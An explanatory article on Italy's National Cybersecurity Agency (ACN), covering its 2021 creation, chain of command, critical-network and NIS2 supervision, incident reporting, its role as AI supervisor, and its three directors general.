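# Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN): founding, structure, leadership and AI supervision

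## Why Italy created the agency in 2021, and who commands it

Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale (ACN), is responsible for the security of the country's computer networks and for helping public offices and companies when someone breaks into their systems. It is based in Rome and works for the prime minister. Law 132 of 2025 and Legislative Decree 179 of 2026 also made it Italy's general supervisor of artificial intelligence systems, so who commands it now matters to anyone who sells or uses AI in Italy.

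### Before the agency

Until 2021, no single Italian office was in charge of cybersecurity. From 2012, much of the work gradually moved to the intelligence services, mainly the Dipartimento delle informazioni per la sicurezza (DIS), which coordinates Italy's two secret services, AISE abroad and AISI at home. DIS ran the national incident response team and was Italy's contact point for other EU states. The Ministry of Economic Development certified technology, oversaw the security of telecoms networks and inspected the private companies in the national cybersecurity perimeter, the set of public and private bodies whose networks are vital to the state. The prime minister's office inspected the public bodies in the perimeter. The Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID), the government agency for digitising public administration, wrote the security rules for public offices.

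Supervision under the NIS directive, the EU's 2016 law on network security, was even more scattered. Italy had over 20 competent authorities because the regions and the autonomous provinces of Trento and Bolzano shared responsibility for health care and drinking water. That count comes from the report Mario Draghi's government used to present the new agency to parliament, printed in the Camera dei deputati's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* (2021).

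In that report, the government first argued that digitalisation had connected companies, public offices and citizens in ways that let a weakness in one place spread to others. The pandemic had made their dependence on digital technology clear. Manufacturers had long put performance, ease of use and price ahead of security, and the ministers said criminals or foreign states might exploit the resulting weaknesses in 5G networks and AI systems.

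They also argued that dividing the tasks was a problem. Companies had often asked for one authority to set security measures, carry out inspections and impose fines, in a field that was already technically and legally difficult. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had national agencies, and Italy needed one office to represent it in Brussels and elsewhere.

The third reason was money. Italy's recovery plan for spending the EU's post-pandemic funds included cybersecurity projects and the creation of a national agency. The cabinet approved the plan on 29 April 2021. This probably explains the timing better than the other two arguments, which had both been true for years. However, the plan only promised an agency, and the June decree legally created ACN.

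### From decree-law to law

Draghi's government issued decree-law 82 on 14 June 2021. A decree-law is an urgent measure that takes effect immediately but lapses unless parliament converts it into law within 60 days. Parliament converted this one, with amendments, through Law 109 of 4 August 2021. The official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, published the consolidated text, *Testo del decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* (2021), the same day. The decree mainly moved existing tasks into a single agency.

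| Task | Before June 2021 | Under decree-law 82/2021 |
|---|---|---|
| National incident response team | DIS | ACN, under the name CSIRT Italia |
| Supervision under the NIS directive | More than 20 authorities | ACN, with ministries and regions as "sector authorities" |
| Inspections in the national perimeter | Prime minister's office (public bodies), Ministry of Economic Development (private ones) | ACN |
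| Security certification | Ministry of Economic Development | ACN |
| Security of telecoms networks | Ministry of Economic Development | ACN |
| Security rules for public administration | AgID | ACN |

Parliament kept this design but changed the controls around it. In the government's version, the prime minister appointed and dismissed the agency's director general and deputy after informing only the president of COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the secret services. The law as passed by Parliament requires a prior cabinet decision, and the prime minister must inform all of COPASIR and the other relevant parliamentary committees. Those other committees also gained a say on the regulations for the agency's organisation and staff.

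Some amendments concerned the agency's relationship with the security services. The government's draft had named the heads of DIS, AISE and AISI among the officials whom the prime minister could invite to the new interministerial committee on cybersecurity. The final text refers only to civil and military authorities, which still lets the prime minister invite the three heads but no longer singles them out. Parliament also added the armed forces to the bodies from which ACN can request help.

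Parliament also made the agency responsible for promoting cryptography, including algorithms developed in Italy, and for approving cloud services for public administration. The agency can train young people doing civilian national service. A technical and scientific committee of unpaid members from industry, universities and research bodies advises it.

### The chain of command

The prime minister is at the top of the chain of command and alone directs overall cybersecurity policy, adopts the national cybersecurity strategy, and appoints and removes the director general and deputy director general. The prime minister also issues directives on cybersecurity and any provisions the agency needs to function. Under a power that predates the agency, if a weakness in a network creates a grave and imminent risk to national security, the prime minister can order the total or partial shutdown of the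 equipment concerned for as long as is strictly necessary. This requires a decision of the CISR, the committee of ministers that deals with intelligence, and the prime minister must inform COPASIR within thirty days. ACN then ensures that the order is carried out.

The prime minister may assign everything except the three reserved powers to a delegated authority, a minister without portfolio or an undersecretary entrusted with intelligence and cybersecurity. Under Giorgia Meloni this is the undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano. The prime minister does not have to appoint a delegated authority and can take back any function at any time. The delegated authority must keep the prime minister constantly informed. The decree joins the two portfolios because ACN would sit outside the intelligence services and the Draghi government wanted one politician to answer for both, according to its report in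 the Camera dei deputati paper.

Ministers contribute to cybersecurity policy through the Comitato interministeriale per la cybersicurezza (CIC). The prime minister chairs it, and in the 2021 text the other members are the delegated authority and ten ministers, including those for foreign affairs, the interior, defence, justice and the economy. The CIC proposes general policy, monitors the strategy and gives an opinion on ACN's budget and accounts, but it does not run the agency. ACN's director general acts as the committee's secretary.

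The director general is the agency's legal representative, the superior of all its staff and the direct contact of the prime minister and the delegated authority. Candidates may be senior judges, state lawyers, top civil servants or full professors, or may come from outside public administration, but they need documented high-level experience in managing innovation. The criteria don't require a background in computer security. The director general and the deputy each serve for up to four years, renewable for up to four more. The article granting the power of dismissal, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, names no grounds, so a prime minister who has the cabinet's agreement need not prove misconduct or failure under it. ACN has its own legal personality and runs its own administration, but it belongs to the executive, unlike the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority.

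The agency has a standing crisis unit, the Nucleo per la cybersicurezza. The director general chairs it or delegates the chair to the deputy. Its other members are the prime minister's military adviser and representatives of DIS, AISE, AISI, the civil protection department and every ministry on the CIC. Between crises, the unit prepares response plans, organises exercises and works out how to share warnings with private operators.

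In outline, CSIRT Italia, the team inside ACN that receives incident reports, passes them to the Nucleo, which also gets information from the police, the military and the intelligence services. If the Nucleo judges an event too large or too serious for the responsible offices to handle alone, it alerts the prime minister or the delegated authority. It also adds members from the health ministry and the fire and civil defence department who can commit their administrations on the spot, and it can call in local authorities and affected companies. From then on it keeps the political leadership informed, coordinates how the prime minister's decisions are carried out and stays in touch with its counterparts in the EU and NATO. Political leaders still make the decisions, and if the prime minister convenes the CISR to manage the crisis, ACN's director general attends.

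Parliament oversees ACN from outside this chain of command. By 30 April each year, the prime minister sends both chambers a report on ACN's activities in the previous year, and by 30 June a separate report to COPASIR on matters of national security. COPASIR has five deputies and five senators, half from the majority and half from the opposition, and its president comes from the opposition. It gives opinions on the agency's internal regulations and can ask to hear the director general.

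COPASIR nonetheless oversees ACN less closely than it does the secret services. It must check "systematically and continuously" that the services respect the constitution and the law. It hears ACN's director general under a different clause, which covers people outside the intelligence system who may have useful information. The 2021 text gives COPASIR no veto, whether over appointments, budgets or regulations.

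### Organisation, staff and money

The decree limits ACN to eight main departments and thirty smaller units, and leaves the rest of its structure to regulations. The agency's only formal organs are the director general and a board of auditors, so no governing board shares or checks the director's authority. Prime ministerial decree 223 of 2021 set out the internal organisation within those limits. The prime minister controlled this step too, needing the economy minister's agreement to adopt the regulation but only opinions from COPASIR, the other parliamentary committees and the CIC.

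ACN started with 300 authorised posts, of which up to 8 were for top managers, up to 24 for other managers and up to 268 for other staff. The prime minister and the economy minister can change the number by decree, within the staff budget, as long as they promptly tell parliament why. The agency can also hire specialists on fixed-term private contracts and draw on up to 50 outside experts. Some of the first staff were to come from DIS, along with the work.

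ACN's permanent staff earn the same as Bank of Italy employees, on the legal ground that their functions and level of responsibility are comparable. Presumably the government also wanted to help the agency compete with private employers for security engineers, which the ordinary civil service has trouble doing, and the decree lets ACN depart from the general rules on public employment. Everyone who works for the agency must keep its secrets, even after leaving.

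The prime minister decides how much the agency needs each year and informs COPASIR, and the budget law then sets the amount. The director general draws up the budget and the accounts, and the prime minister approves both after the CIC gives its opinion. The Court of Auditors then examines them. ACN also receives fees for services, EU grants, earnings from its inventions, and the fines it imposes under the rules on network security, the perimeter and electronic communications. An authority that keeps its own fines has some incentive to impose them, but the government's control of the budget probably matters more.

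Public figures on current resources are rough. In November 2026 Mantovano said that the resources are there and that the 2027 budget law sets aside €298.9 million for cybersecurity, according to Zazoom's *Cybersicurezza Mantovano* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. That sum is for cybersecurity and not necessarily ACN's budget. Three days later the agency's deputy director, Nunzia Ciardi, called on Italy to invest more against cyberattacks, in an interview with la Repubblica that Zazoom's *Ciardi* (2026) summarised.

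Vittorio Colao, Draghi's minister for innovation, had a large part in creating ACN and complains about the kind of people in the field as well as the amount of money. *Serve un'accelerazione, più ingegneri e meno giuristi per la sfida hacker* (Pace, 2026) quotes an interview in which Colao recalled that the idea in 2021 was an authority with very strong operational and technical capacities, able to help public bodies and companies. Asked whether the agency still lives up to that, he replied that the field needs more engineers and computer scientists and somewhat fewer lawyers and economists. He thinks Italians specialise in certificates of every kind and neglect the substance. This is a former minister's opinion, given without staffing figures, but it fits the legal text, which gives ACN a great deal of certifying, inspecting and rule-writing to do.

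### Who does what

The Draghi government concentrated the work of making networks resilient in ACN. It deliberately left intelligence gathering on attackers with the secret services, military cyber defence with the Ministry of Defence, and the prevention and prosecution of crime with the police. ACN coordinates with these bodies but has no authority over them.

If an attack shuts down a large hospital's computers, the hospital reports it to CSIRT Italia, which helps it recover and warns others who run the same software. The Polizia Postale, the police branch for computer crime, looks for the culprits. If the evidence points to a foreign government, AISE and AISI get involved, and DIS coordinates their findings. ACN may later inspect the hospital's defences, but it cannot arrest anyone or retaliate.

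Even within network protection, ACN's authority has exceptions. A secrecy office inside DIS remains responsible for classified information systems. The police and the armed forces carry out the perimeter inspections of networks that serve policing, public order or military defence, and send the results onward. The defence and interior ministries can certify the security of their own systems once ACN has accredited their laboratories. ACN, created in 2021 as the single authority, therefore fills that role mainly for civilian networks. In *Cyber, cosa c'è nel ddl Difesa per la risposta alle minacce informatiche*, Luigi Romano (2026) still described responsibilities overall as dispersed.

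### Inside or outside the intelligence services

Taking all this away from DIS was the most contested part of the design, and the argument has since resumed. The government's main reason in 2021 was that DIS had, since 2012, acquired tasks that concerned national security but were "certainly not typical" of a secret service, in the words of the report to the Camera dei deputati. Its second reason was speed. The CISR deals with secret matters and follows procedures to match, so a separate committee and agency could work with fewer formalities.

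A civilian agency may also be more practical than a secret service for ACN's work, most of which is public or semi-public. ACN issues alerts, inspects and fines companies, approves cloud services and signs agreements with universities. A company that has just lost its customers' data may hesitate to call anyone, and would find it harder to call a secret service than a civilian agency.

Other countries' practice only partly supports the government's case for keeping cybersecurity apart from intelligence. France and Germany separate their cybersecurity agencies from their intelligence services, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre deals with private companies even though it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the British model is workable. Italy also did not separate the two completely. The government adapted ACN's legal form from the 2007 law on the secret services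 instead of using the ordinary template for government agencies. The same politician may supervise both ACN and the intelligence services, and all three intelligence bodies have a seat in the crisis unit.

In November 2026, during a wave of cyberattacks, critics again questioned ACN's place outside the intelligence sector. L'Opinionista's *Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, Mancini* (2026) reported that Marco Mancini, a former secret agent and DIS manager, called it the wrong choice on the Rai 3 programme *Filorosso* on 10 November. Mancini worried most about the vulnerability of Italy's technological infrastructure. A few days later Marco Minniti, a former interior minister who once had political charge of the secret services, called for an intelligence service dedicated to cybersecurity. He pointed to blocked supermarket refrigerators, breached blood banks and schools evacuated after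 emails from someone calling himself "Mikhail Andropov", according to Zazoom's *Minniti* (2026).

Minniti's proposal would add a service, and in principle ACN could stay where it is. Mancini objects to ACN itself, and he has a serious argument, because defenders do better when they know who is likely to attack and how, and every institutional border slows the sharing of that knowledge. But the evidence offered so far does not show that ACN should move. Infrastructure is vulnerable mostly because of old software, poor maintenance and thin budgets, and moving an agency from one body under the prime minister to another fixes none of these. ACN linked the refrigerator attacks to software that had not been updated, according to a headline listed in Zazoom's *Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale Mancini* (2026). A critic arguing for a move would need to point to an attack that the secret services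 saw coming and that ACN learned of too late. Neither Mancini nor Minniti cites one in these reports. Both also spent part of their careers close to the services that would gain from a move.

Meanwhile, the government has been strengthening other bodies that deal with cybersecurity. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, announced 300 new computer inspectors for the police on 19 November, according to Secolo d'Italia's *Cybersicurezza, la carica dei Trecento* (2026). ACN's entire authorised staff when it was founded was the same size.

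The larger change concerns the military. Parliament has several texts on the subject before it, and the deputy Nino Minardo has put forward a bill on a military cyber role. The government's bill, which the defence minister Guido Crosetto promoted, has gone furthest. The draft of early August already put the chief of the defence staff in command of military cyber operations, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *nel Ddl di riforma lo spazio cyber e' 'interesse nazionale per sicurezza'*. The chief would become the defence sector's "cyber authority", with a new joint training centre and about 1,200 trained specialists once the system is fully running.

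On paper, the bill takes nothing from ACN. Romano found that it does not change the balance with the rest of the national system or touch the powers of DIS, AISE and AISI. But the bill introduces a "cyberspace of national interest" for military defence and security, which includes industrial systems, connected devices and the electromagnetic spectrum as well as computer networks, and its exact boundary is not yet settled. Read broadly, it could cover civilian systems that ACN already protects, such as power stations, and two authorities would then have a claim to the same system. The Senate committee approved the bill on 25 November, as il Giornale's *La Difesa italiana cambia volto* (2026) reported, and the full Senate was due to take it up in December.

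## How the agency protects critical networks

ACN's strictest rules apply to the national cybersecurity perimeter, which decree-law 105 of 21 September 2019 created two years before the agency existed. ACN began taking over the perimeter on 16 September 2021, according to its *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2021* (2022). NIS2, the 2022 EU directive that replaced the NIS directive, sets lighter rules for a much larger group of organisations.

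### The perimeter, step by step

A company that runs part of the electricity grid, for example, belongs in the perimeter if it provides a service essential to civil, social or economic life and if the failure or misuse of its networks could harm national security. The ministry responsible for energy proposes the company to a committee of ministries chaired by ACN's director general. The CIC then nominates the company, and the prime minister adds it to the list by decree. The government informs the company but does not publish the list, which decree-law 105 exempts from the public's right to see official documents. The list contained 121 bodies in 11 sectors at the end of 2025, according to ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026).

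The company now has six months to submit an inventory of the networks, systems and services that the essential service depends on, and describe how they are built. It must update this inventory at least once a year. A grid operator would list its control room servers and the links to its substations, but probably not the website where customers read their bills.

Everything in the inventory must meet the security measures in prime ministerial decree 81 of 2021. These follow Italy's national cybersecurity framework, which adapts an American standard, and include access control, backups, staff training, monitoring and recovery plans. The company introduces them in two stages, starting with the more urgent ones.

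If the company wants new network equipment to control its substations, it must notify the Centro di valutazione e certificazione nazionale (CVCN) before awarding the contract. The CVCN is ACN's national evaluation centre and screens certain categories of technology for the perimeter. It has 45 days, extendable by 15, to make preliminary checks and decide which tests to require. If it requires any, the tender or contract must make the purchase conditional on them. The supplier then builds a test environment that resembles the company's network but is separate from it, so that untested equipment cannot endanger the live grid. This phase has no deadline. Finally, the CVCN or an accredited laboratory has 60 days to check the security functions and try to break in. The outcome is an approval, an approval with conditions or a rejection.

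In 2025 the three phases took 39, 123 and 51 days on average, or about seven months for a purchase that goes through all of them. During that time, a company replacing old and insecure equipment has to keep using it. The CVCN says it cut the preparation phase by about a third compared with 2024, but it had 112 open cases at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. Notifications about industrial control equipment, which takes longer to test, rose from 23 to 37.

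In 29 tests in 2025, ACN found 38 previously unreported vulnerabilities, 28 of them of high or critical severity. Manufacturers had corrected six and were working on another 11, while ACN was still discussing the other 21 with them. This is probably the best evidence that the perimeter has practical benefits, since the corrections also help anyone else who uses the same products.

A year later, an intruder gets into the substation network with a stolen password. Under Decree 81, the company must notify CSIRT Italia within six hours of becoming aware of the incident, or within one hour if the incident is among the most serious, such as interference with the control of the physical process. The first report will often have little detail, because after six hours the company may know that someone got in but not how. In 2025 the government added unauthorised access or abuse of access rights to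 the incidents that must be reported within six hours. This includes employees looking at data they have no reason to see.

The company does not break the law by being hacked. It risks a fine if it neglected one of the earlier steps:

| Violation under decree-law 105/2019 | Fine |
|---|---|
| No inventory, or no update | €200,000 to €1.2 million |
| Security measures not adopted, or incident not reported | €250,000 to €1.5 million |
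| CVCN not notified, or equipment used without passing its tests | €300,000 to €1.8 million |

Violating the equipment rules can also bar the people responsible from management posts for three years. Giving false information to obstruct an inspection is a crime punishable by one to three years in prison. The fines are small for a large energy group, and its managers may worry more about the personal penalties.

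### The wider NIS2 regime

Legislative decree 138 of 2024 brought NIS2 into Italian law. It covers organisations mainly by sector and size, and they have to register themselves on ACN's platform. More than 30,000 did so in the first round. ACN checked them and listed over 21,800, including more than 4,000 manufacturers, 3,000 food businesses and 2,000 health care organisations. About 1,600 organisations asked for an exemption, arguing that the size rule affected them disproportionately, and ACN granted 31% of the requests.

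| | Perimeter | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | National security | Reliable services across the EU |
| Organisations at the end of 2025 | 121 | More than 21,800 |
| How they enter | The government selects them | They register and ACN checks |
| Screening of equipment before purchase | Yes, for certain categories | No general requirement |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 1 or 6 hours | Within 24 hours |
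| Highest fine | €1.8 million | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The NIS2 maximum in the table is for "essential" entities. "Important" entities, which are generally smaller or in less critical sectors, face fines of up to €7 million or 1.4% of turnover. NIS2 imposes lighter duties than the perimeter but higher fines, because the EU set its fines as a share of turnover, while Italy set fixed sums for the perimeter in 2019. The two regimes can also apply to the same company, so the grid company would follow the perimeter rules for its substations and NIS2 for its billing system.

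So far, ACN has mostly explained the rules to these organisations rather than checked their compliance. It has done this through guidelines and a help desk that handled over 45,000 exchanges in 2025. Each organisation has nine months from the notice of its listing to begin reporting significant incidents, and 18 months to adopt basic security measures. For most of the first group, reporting began in January 2026 and the deadline for the measures fell that autumn. ACN plans to expand its checks gradually from January 2027. Explaining the rules first is sensible because thousands of companies are new to this kind of regulation, but it leaves unclear how strictly ACN will enforce them.

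### What CSIRT Italia does with a report

When the grid company's report arrives, analysts at CSIRT Italia first decide whether it describes an event or an incident. ACN defines an *event* as something that could affect at least one Italian organisation. It becomes an *incident* only when the victim or CSIRT Italia confirms that it had an effect, such as stolen data or an interrupted service. The analysts may study the malicious software, ask the company for more information and assess whether the same weakness threatens others.

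CSIRT Italia can also help the victim, remotely or on site. A team collects digital evidence, plans the clean-up and recovery with the victim's technicians, and checks that the fixes work. ACN did this 55 times in 2025, up from 40 in 2024, and more than half of the cases were in central or local government. If an incident report points to a crime that prosecutors can pursue without a complaint from the victim, CSIRT Italia forwards it to the interior ministry's cyber police.

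The team does most of its work without first receiving a report. In 2025 it received 661 formal incident notifications and sent 46,867 warnings, many of them about weaknesses it had found by monitoring systems exposed to the internet. Law 90 of 2024 gives organisations 15 days to fix a specific vulnerability that ACN points out to them, unless they have a technical or organisational reason for delay.

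A general alert does not have that force. On 15 June 2026, CSIRT Italia published one about a critical flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a program for running websites, which attackers were already exploiting. In July, attackers used the flaw to deface over 60 Italian sites, mostly those of local authorities, according to ACN's *Operational Summary Luglio 2026* (2026). The damage was limited to altered pages, but dozens of offices had still not acted on the public alert weeks after it was issued.

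That delay may soon matter more. On 24 November, CSIRT Italia described attacks in which AI agents can compromise many systems within a few hours, according to Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026). A day later, ACN's director general, Andrea Quacivi, urged public and private executives to deal with their outdated technology at once because it could prove fatal, according to Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026). ACN can issue its warnings faster but cannot install the updates itself.

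### The 2022–2026 strategy

The National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the prime minister adopted in May 2022, is meant to deal with such weaknesses over several years. It aims to protect important systems, respond to attacks and crises, and develop digital technology safely. Training, public awareness and cooperation support all three aims. An implementation plan divides the work into 82 measures and assigns them to ministries and other bodies.

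ACN checks progress every four months and collects the administrations' funding requests. In July 2025 the government allocated €57.6 million for 2025–2027, 91% of it to central administrations, on top of larger sums in the previous two years. By the end of 2025, 60 measures were complete and 22 were under way.

Completion varied widely by area. According to ACN, the responsible bodies had completed all eight measures on cooperation and all four on fighting cybercrime, but only one of the five on protecting national infrastructure and three of the eight on national cyber services. The measures closest to ACN's core purpose are therefore among the least complete, perhaps because building a technical service takes longer than joining an international forum. Completing a measure also shows only that an administration did what the plan required, not that its networks became harder to attack.

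The strategy expires in 2026. ACN began assessing the country's needs for the next strategy in 2025, but the government had not yet adopted it when ACN reported to parliament in May 2026.

### What the incident counts measure

In March 2026, ACN counted 436 events and 313 confirmed incidents, 81% more incidents than in February. In July, the latest month with a detailed breakdown available, it counted 305 events and 188 incidents. The monthly average in 2025 was 227 events and 51 incidents.

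These figures rose as the reporting rules changed. NIS2 reporting became fully operational in January 2026, when thousands of companies that could previously have kept an incident to themselves had to start reporting to CSIRT Italia. *Attacchi Cyber in Italia* (2026), a summary of ACN's data by the IT company AESSE, gives 39 confirmed incidents for January. If that is right, the count rose eightfold in two months. Attackers are unlikely to have become eight times as successful in that time, but organisations learning to use a new reporting system could easily produce such a jump.

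Fewer than a quarter of events were confirmed incidents in 2025, compared with 72% in March 2026 and 62% in July. Reporting under NIS2 may explain the increase. Companies report significant incidents, so their reports tend to concern events with an effect already established, while much of what CSIRT Italia finds on its own has no confirmed effect.

ACN says that the new reports allowed it to see more and that the effects of incidents did not grow. This is plausible, but the agency compares July with the average of the preceding months, most of which also came after the change, so the comparison cannot rule out that attacks became worse at the start of the year. A better test would follow the same group of organisations under the same rules, or count things that are hard to hide, such as days of interrupted hospital services.

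Interior Minister Piantedosi said on 19 November that the police centre for protecting critical infrastructure had dealt with 7,261 attacks since January, 9% fewer than in 2025, according to Italpress' *Cybersicurezza, Piantedosi "Da inizio anno 7.261 attacchi, 9% in meno"* (2026). The police count what their own centre detects and handles, and their definitions differ from ACN's, so their total can fall while ACN's rises.

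The counts are an equally poor measure of how well ACN does its job. In 2025, events rose by 38% but incidents by only 7%, and ACN attributes the gap mainly to its own warnings. But ACN also reports that most of the extra events came from campaigns by politically motivated hackers who flooded websites with traffic, almost always without significant effect. Those campaigns would have widened the gap even if ACN had warned nobody. It would also be unfair to blame the agency for the rise in 2026, since the counts go up if companies trust ACN enough to report more.

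### Inspections, tests, certificates and fines

This work has given ACN most of a supervisor's usual tools, including those it will also need to inspect AI systems. It has used some of these tools much more than others.

Inspectors first review an organisation's documents, then visit to check whether they match what it does in practice. They look at who has access to what, whether software is up to date, how the organisation encrypts data and whether it could keep working after an attack. In 2025, ACN carried out 15 inspections of testing laboratories that wanted accreditation, but began only two inspections among the 121 perimeter bodies and one at a cloud provider.

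The National Cybersecurity Agency's *Italian National Cybersecurity Strategy* planned for the agency to have 800 staff by 2027. ACN had 422 at the end of 2025, and the government has authorised up to 669 from 2026, largely because of the EU's NIS2 directive.

ACN has more experience with technical testing. Besides the CVCN's own staff, it can use 14 accredited laboratories, whose examiners it also tests. Its certification body, OCSI, issues security certificates to manufacturers that apply for them. It issued ten in 2025, and about half of the applications come from US-based companies. OCSI now works under a common EU scheme. Because ACN both houses OCSI and serves as the national authority for certification, an outside check matters, and Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, provides one.

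Another law makes ACN responsible for checking products on the market under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security rules for products with digital components. This will extend its work beyond critical networks to products anyone can buy, such as routers and software.

Fines are the least tested tool under NIS2, because ACN is only now moving from explaining the rules to enforcing them. It has a division for penalty proceedings, but with so few inspections it will rely heavily on organisations' own disclosures. Companies may report less if ACN punishes the failings revealed in honest incident reports, but they have less reason to spend money on security if it never does.

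## Three directors: Baldoni, Frattasi and Quacivi

ACN has had three directors general in just over five years, and the first two both resigned before completing a four-year term.

| Director | Background | In office | Government that chose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Baldoni | Computer science professor | August 2021 to March 2023 | Draghi |
| Bruno Frattasi | Prefect with a law degree | March 2023 to May 2026 | Meloni |
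| Andrea Quacivi | IT manager with an economics degree | Since June 2026 | Meloni |

### Roberto Baldoni

Baldoni, a professor at Rome's Sapienza University, had been the deputy director of DIS responsible for cybersecurity, so part of his old job moved to ACN with him. Otherwise he started with little more than a decree and a list of tasks that other offices were still carrying out.

Baldoni spent much of his term building the organisation. The Draghi government issued the regulations on ACN's structure and staff on 9 December 2021, four months after he started. Franco Gabrielli, then the delegated authority, appointed the nine members of the technical and scientific committee, which the director general chairs. In its press release on the appointments, ACN said it was completing its organisation at a rapid pace. Baldoni's staff also took over the national perimeter and prepared the strategy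 that Draghi adopted in May 2022.

Meloni's government took office in October 2022 and faced a very public crisis within months. On 5 February 2023, ACN warned of a massive attack on servers running VMware ESXi, software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. The attackers exploited a flaw known since 2021. The telecoms company TIM's network failed the same day because of a problem with international data traffic, which probably made the attack look worse than it was. The next day, ACN reported that the attackers had reached no critical systems. Later that month, after Meloni visited Kyiv, the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) attacked the websites of Italian companies and institutions.

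Baldoni resigned on 7 March. Avionews reported in *Frattasi head of Italian cybersecurity* that he returned the post to the government, which chose someone else. Other press accounts attributed the resignation to differences with Meloni's government after the attacks. Startmag reported in *Who is Andrea Quacivi, the new head of the Cybersecurity Agency* that the government did not much appreciate Baldoni. NoName057(16) celebrated his departure on Telegram as its own success.

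A political falling-out is plausible, since Meloni had inherited Baldoni from Draghi and he left a month after the ESXi attack. But these accounts don't identify a decision the two sides disagreed on. The attack is a poor reason to fault him, because the servers' owners had had two years to install the patch and ACN could not install it for them. Any break was incomplete, since Baldoni later became an adviser on cybersecurity and technology at the Italian embassy in Washington, according to Startmag.

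### Bruno Frattasi

On 9 March 2023, two days after Baldoni resigned, the cabinet approved Meloni's nomination of Frattasi, the prefect of Rome. A prefect is a senior interior ministry official who represents the national government in a province. Frattasi, born in Naples in 1956, began that career in 1981. He had been chief of staff to the interior minister Luciana Lamorgese, had spent a year running the agency that manages property seized from organised crime, and had written about anti-mafia law and tracing payments in public contracts. Decode39's profile, *Bruno Frattasi is the new head of Italy's Cyber Agency*, lists no job in computing.

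When he took over, ACN was responsible for managing the €623 million that the recovery plan had set aside to strengthen cybersecurity in public administration. Much of that work consists of tenders, deadlines and agreements with ministries, so his understanding of public contracts made him a more natural choice than his lack of technical training suggests.

The agency's duties then grew faster than its staff. Law 90 of 2024 gave more force to the agency's warnings about specific vulnerabilities, NIS2 brought more than 20,000 organisations under its supervision, and Law 132 of 2025 added AI to its duties. ACN adopted a new internal structure in June 2024. By the end of 2025, its staff was only about 40% larger than the 300 posts it began with.

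Frattasi's best argument for his record was the Milan–Cortina Winter Olympics of February 2026. Perrone's *Cybersecurity changes* reports that he cited the Games as an example of how well Italy could protect itself. For the Games, ACN worked with the Ministry of Defence, the Polizia Postale and the intelligence services. Activist groups, often with state sponsors, flooded official websites with traffic, especially in the first days. Deputy director Nunzia Ciardi said in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ciardi (Acn): "More reports on cyber risk"* (2026) that only 6% of that month's incidents took a website offline, and never for more than 15 minutes.

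That is a good result, though ACN is assessing its own work, and floods of traffic rarely do lasting damage. Startmag also reports no recorded sabotage of the Games, so either the defences held or nobody capable of worse made a serious attempt.

His critics could also point to the hacking of Almaviva, an IT company, after which sensitive data belonging to the state railways ended up on the dark web, and to the computer failures that disrupted the justice ministry and court offices across the country in early May 2026. Startmag lists both among the agency's troubles, although it describes the second as a series of mishaps, not an attack.

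The break-in at the Uffizi Galleries in Florence attracted the most attention, and the facts are in dispute. Startmag wrote that hackers had controlled the museum's security system for a long time, perhaps since summer 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Uffizi under hacker blackmail, works in vaults and doors bricked up* reported that prosecutors, the Polizia Postale and ACN were investigating attempted extortion and unauthorised access, and that the museum had rushed the Medici treasure into a vault. Corriere della Sera reported that the hackers had sent a ransom demand to the museum director's personal phone and threatened to sell stolen information. The museum denied the newspaper's account of stolen data and, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Hackers at the Uffizi*, said there was no evidence that the hackers had maps related to its security systems.

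ACN did not run any of these networks, and neither Startmag nor Perrone identifies anything the agency failed to do in these cases. Still, if intruders were inside a famous museum's systems for months, ACN's monitoring missed them or its warnings had no effect.

The most damaging allegations concerned hiring. In 2025 the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano alleged that ACN had hired relatives and friends of politicians and senior officials, often with CVs that did not fit their duties, and paid them very high salaries. Startmag's summary of these reports includes no reply from the agency on hiring. Il Fatto also reported that anyone could find the private phone numbers of Italy's highest officials online. According to Startmag, Frattasi's staff called that story a hoax, and the newspaper stood by it.

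The hiring allegations are unproven, but ACN is more exposed to such suspicion than an ordinary government office because its freedom in hiring also makes favouritism easier. Publishing how it chose the specialists it employs on private contracts would be a better answer than a general denial.

Frattasi resigned in May 2026, almost a year before his term was due to end, citing personal reasons. Startmag reported that his departure ended long-rumoured tensions with Mantovano, the delegated authority, and suggested that the Uffizi affair could have ended his tenure. Perrone describes friction inside the government over Nino Minardo's bill to give the armed forces a larger role in cyberspace, which stalled partly because Mantovano was wary of it. She doesn't say whether Frattasi took a side, but writes that Mantovano had the main say in choosing his successor.

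The stated reason for Frattasi's departure may be true, since he was 70. Startmag's account of a rift is based on talk in press circles and describes no specific quarrel. ACN's first two directors both left early while Mantovano was the delegated authority. If the reports of disagreement are right in either case, keeping the job depends heavily on good relations with the prime minister's office.

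### Andrea Quacivi

On 22 May 2026 the cabinet took note of Frattasi's resignation and, on Meloni's proposal, appointed Quacivi. The official communiqué appears in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 175 del 22 maggio 2026* (2026), a bulletin of the Italian builders' association. Quacivi signed ACN's *Bando per l'attivazione dei tirocini curriculari presso l'Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale* (2026), an internship notice of 1 July that cites the prime ministerial decree appointing him.

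Quacivi studied economics and worked as a consultant at Arthur Andersen and then at the telecoms company Wind. In 2007 he joined Sogei, which provides the economy ministry's IT, and he became its chief executive in 2017. He also sits on the board of the foundation that runs Italy's national research centre for supercomputing, big data and quantum computing in Bologna. He came to ACN with experience running the kind of large public system that the agency tries to protect.

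Quacivi's deputy is still Ciardi, a former head of the Polizia Postale who has held the post since 2021 and was speaking publicly as deputy director in November 2026. On 12 June, Quacivi delegated operations, public awareness and training to Ciardi. Ciardi, who is in charge of much of the agency's emergency work, has served under all three directors, which probably makes each change of director less disruptive.

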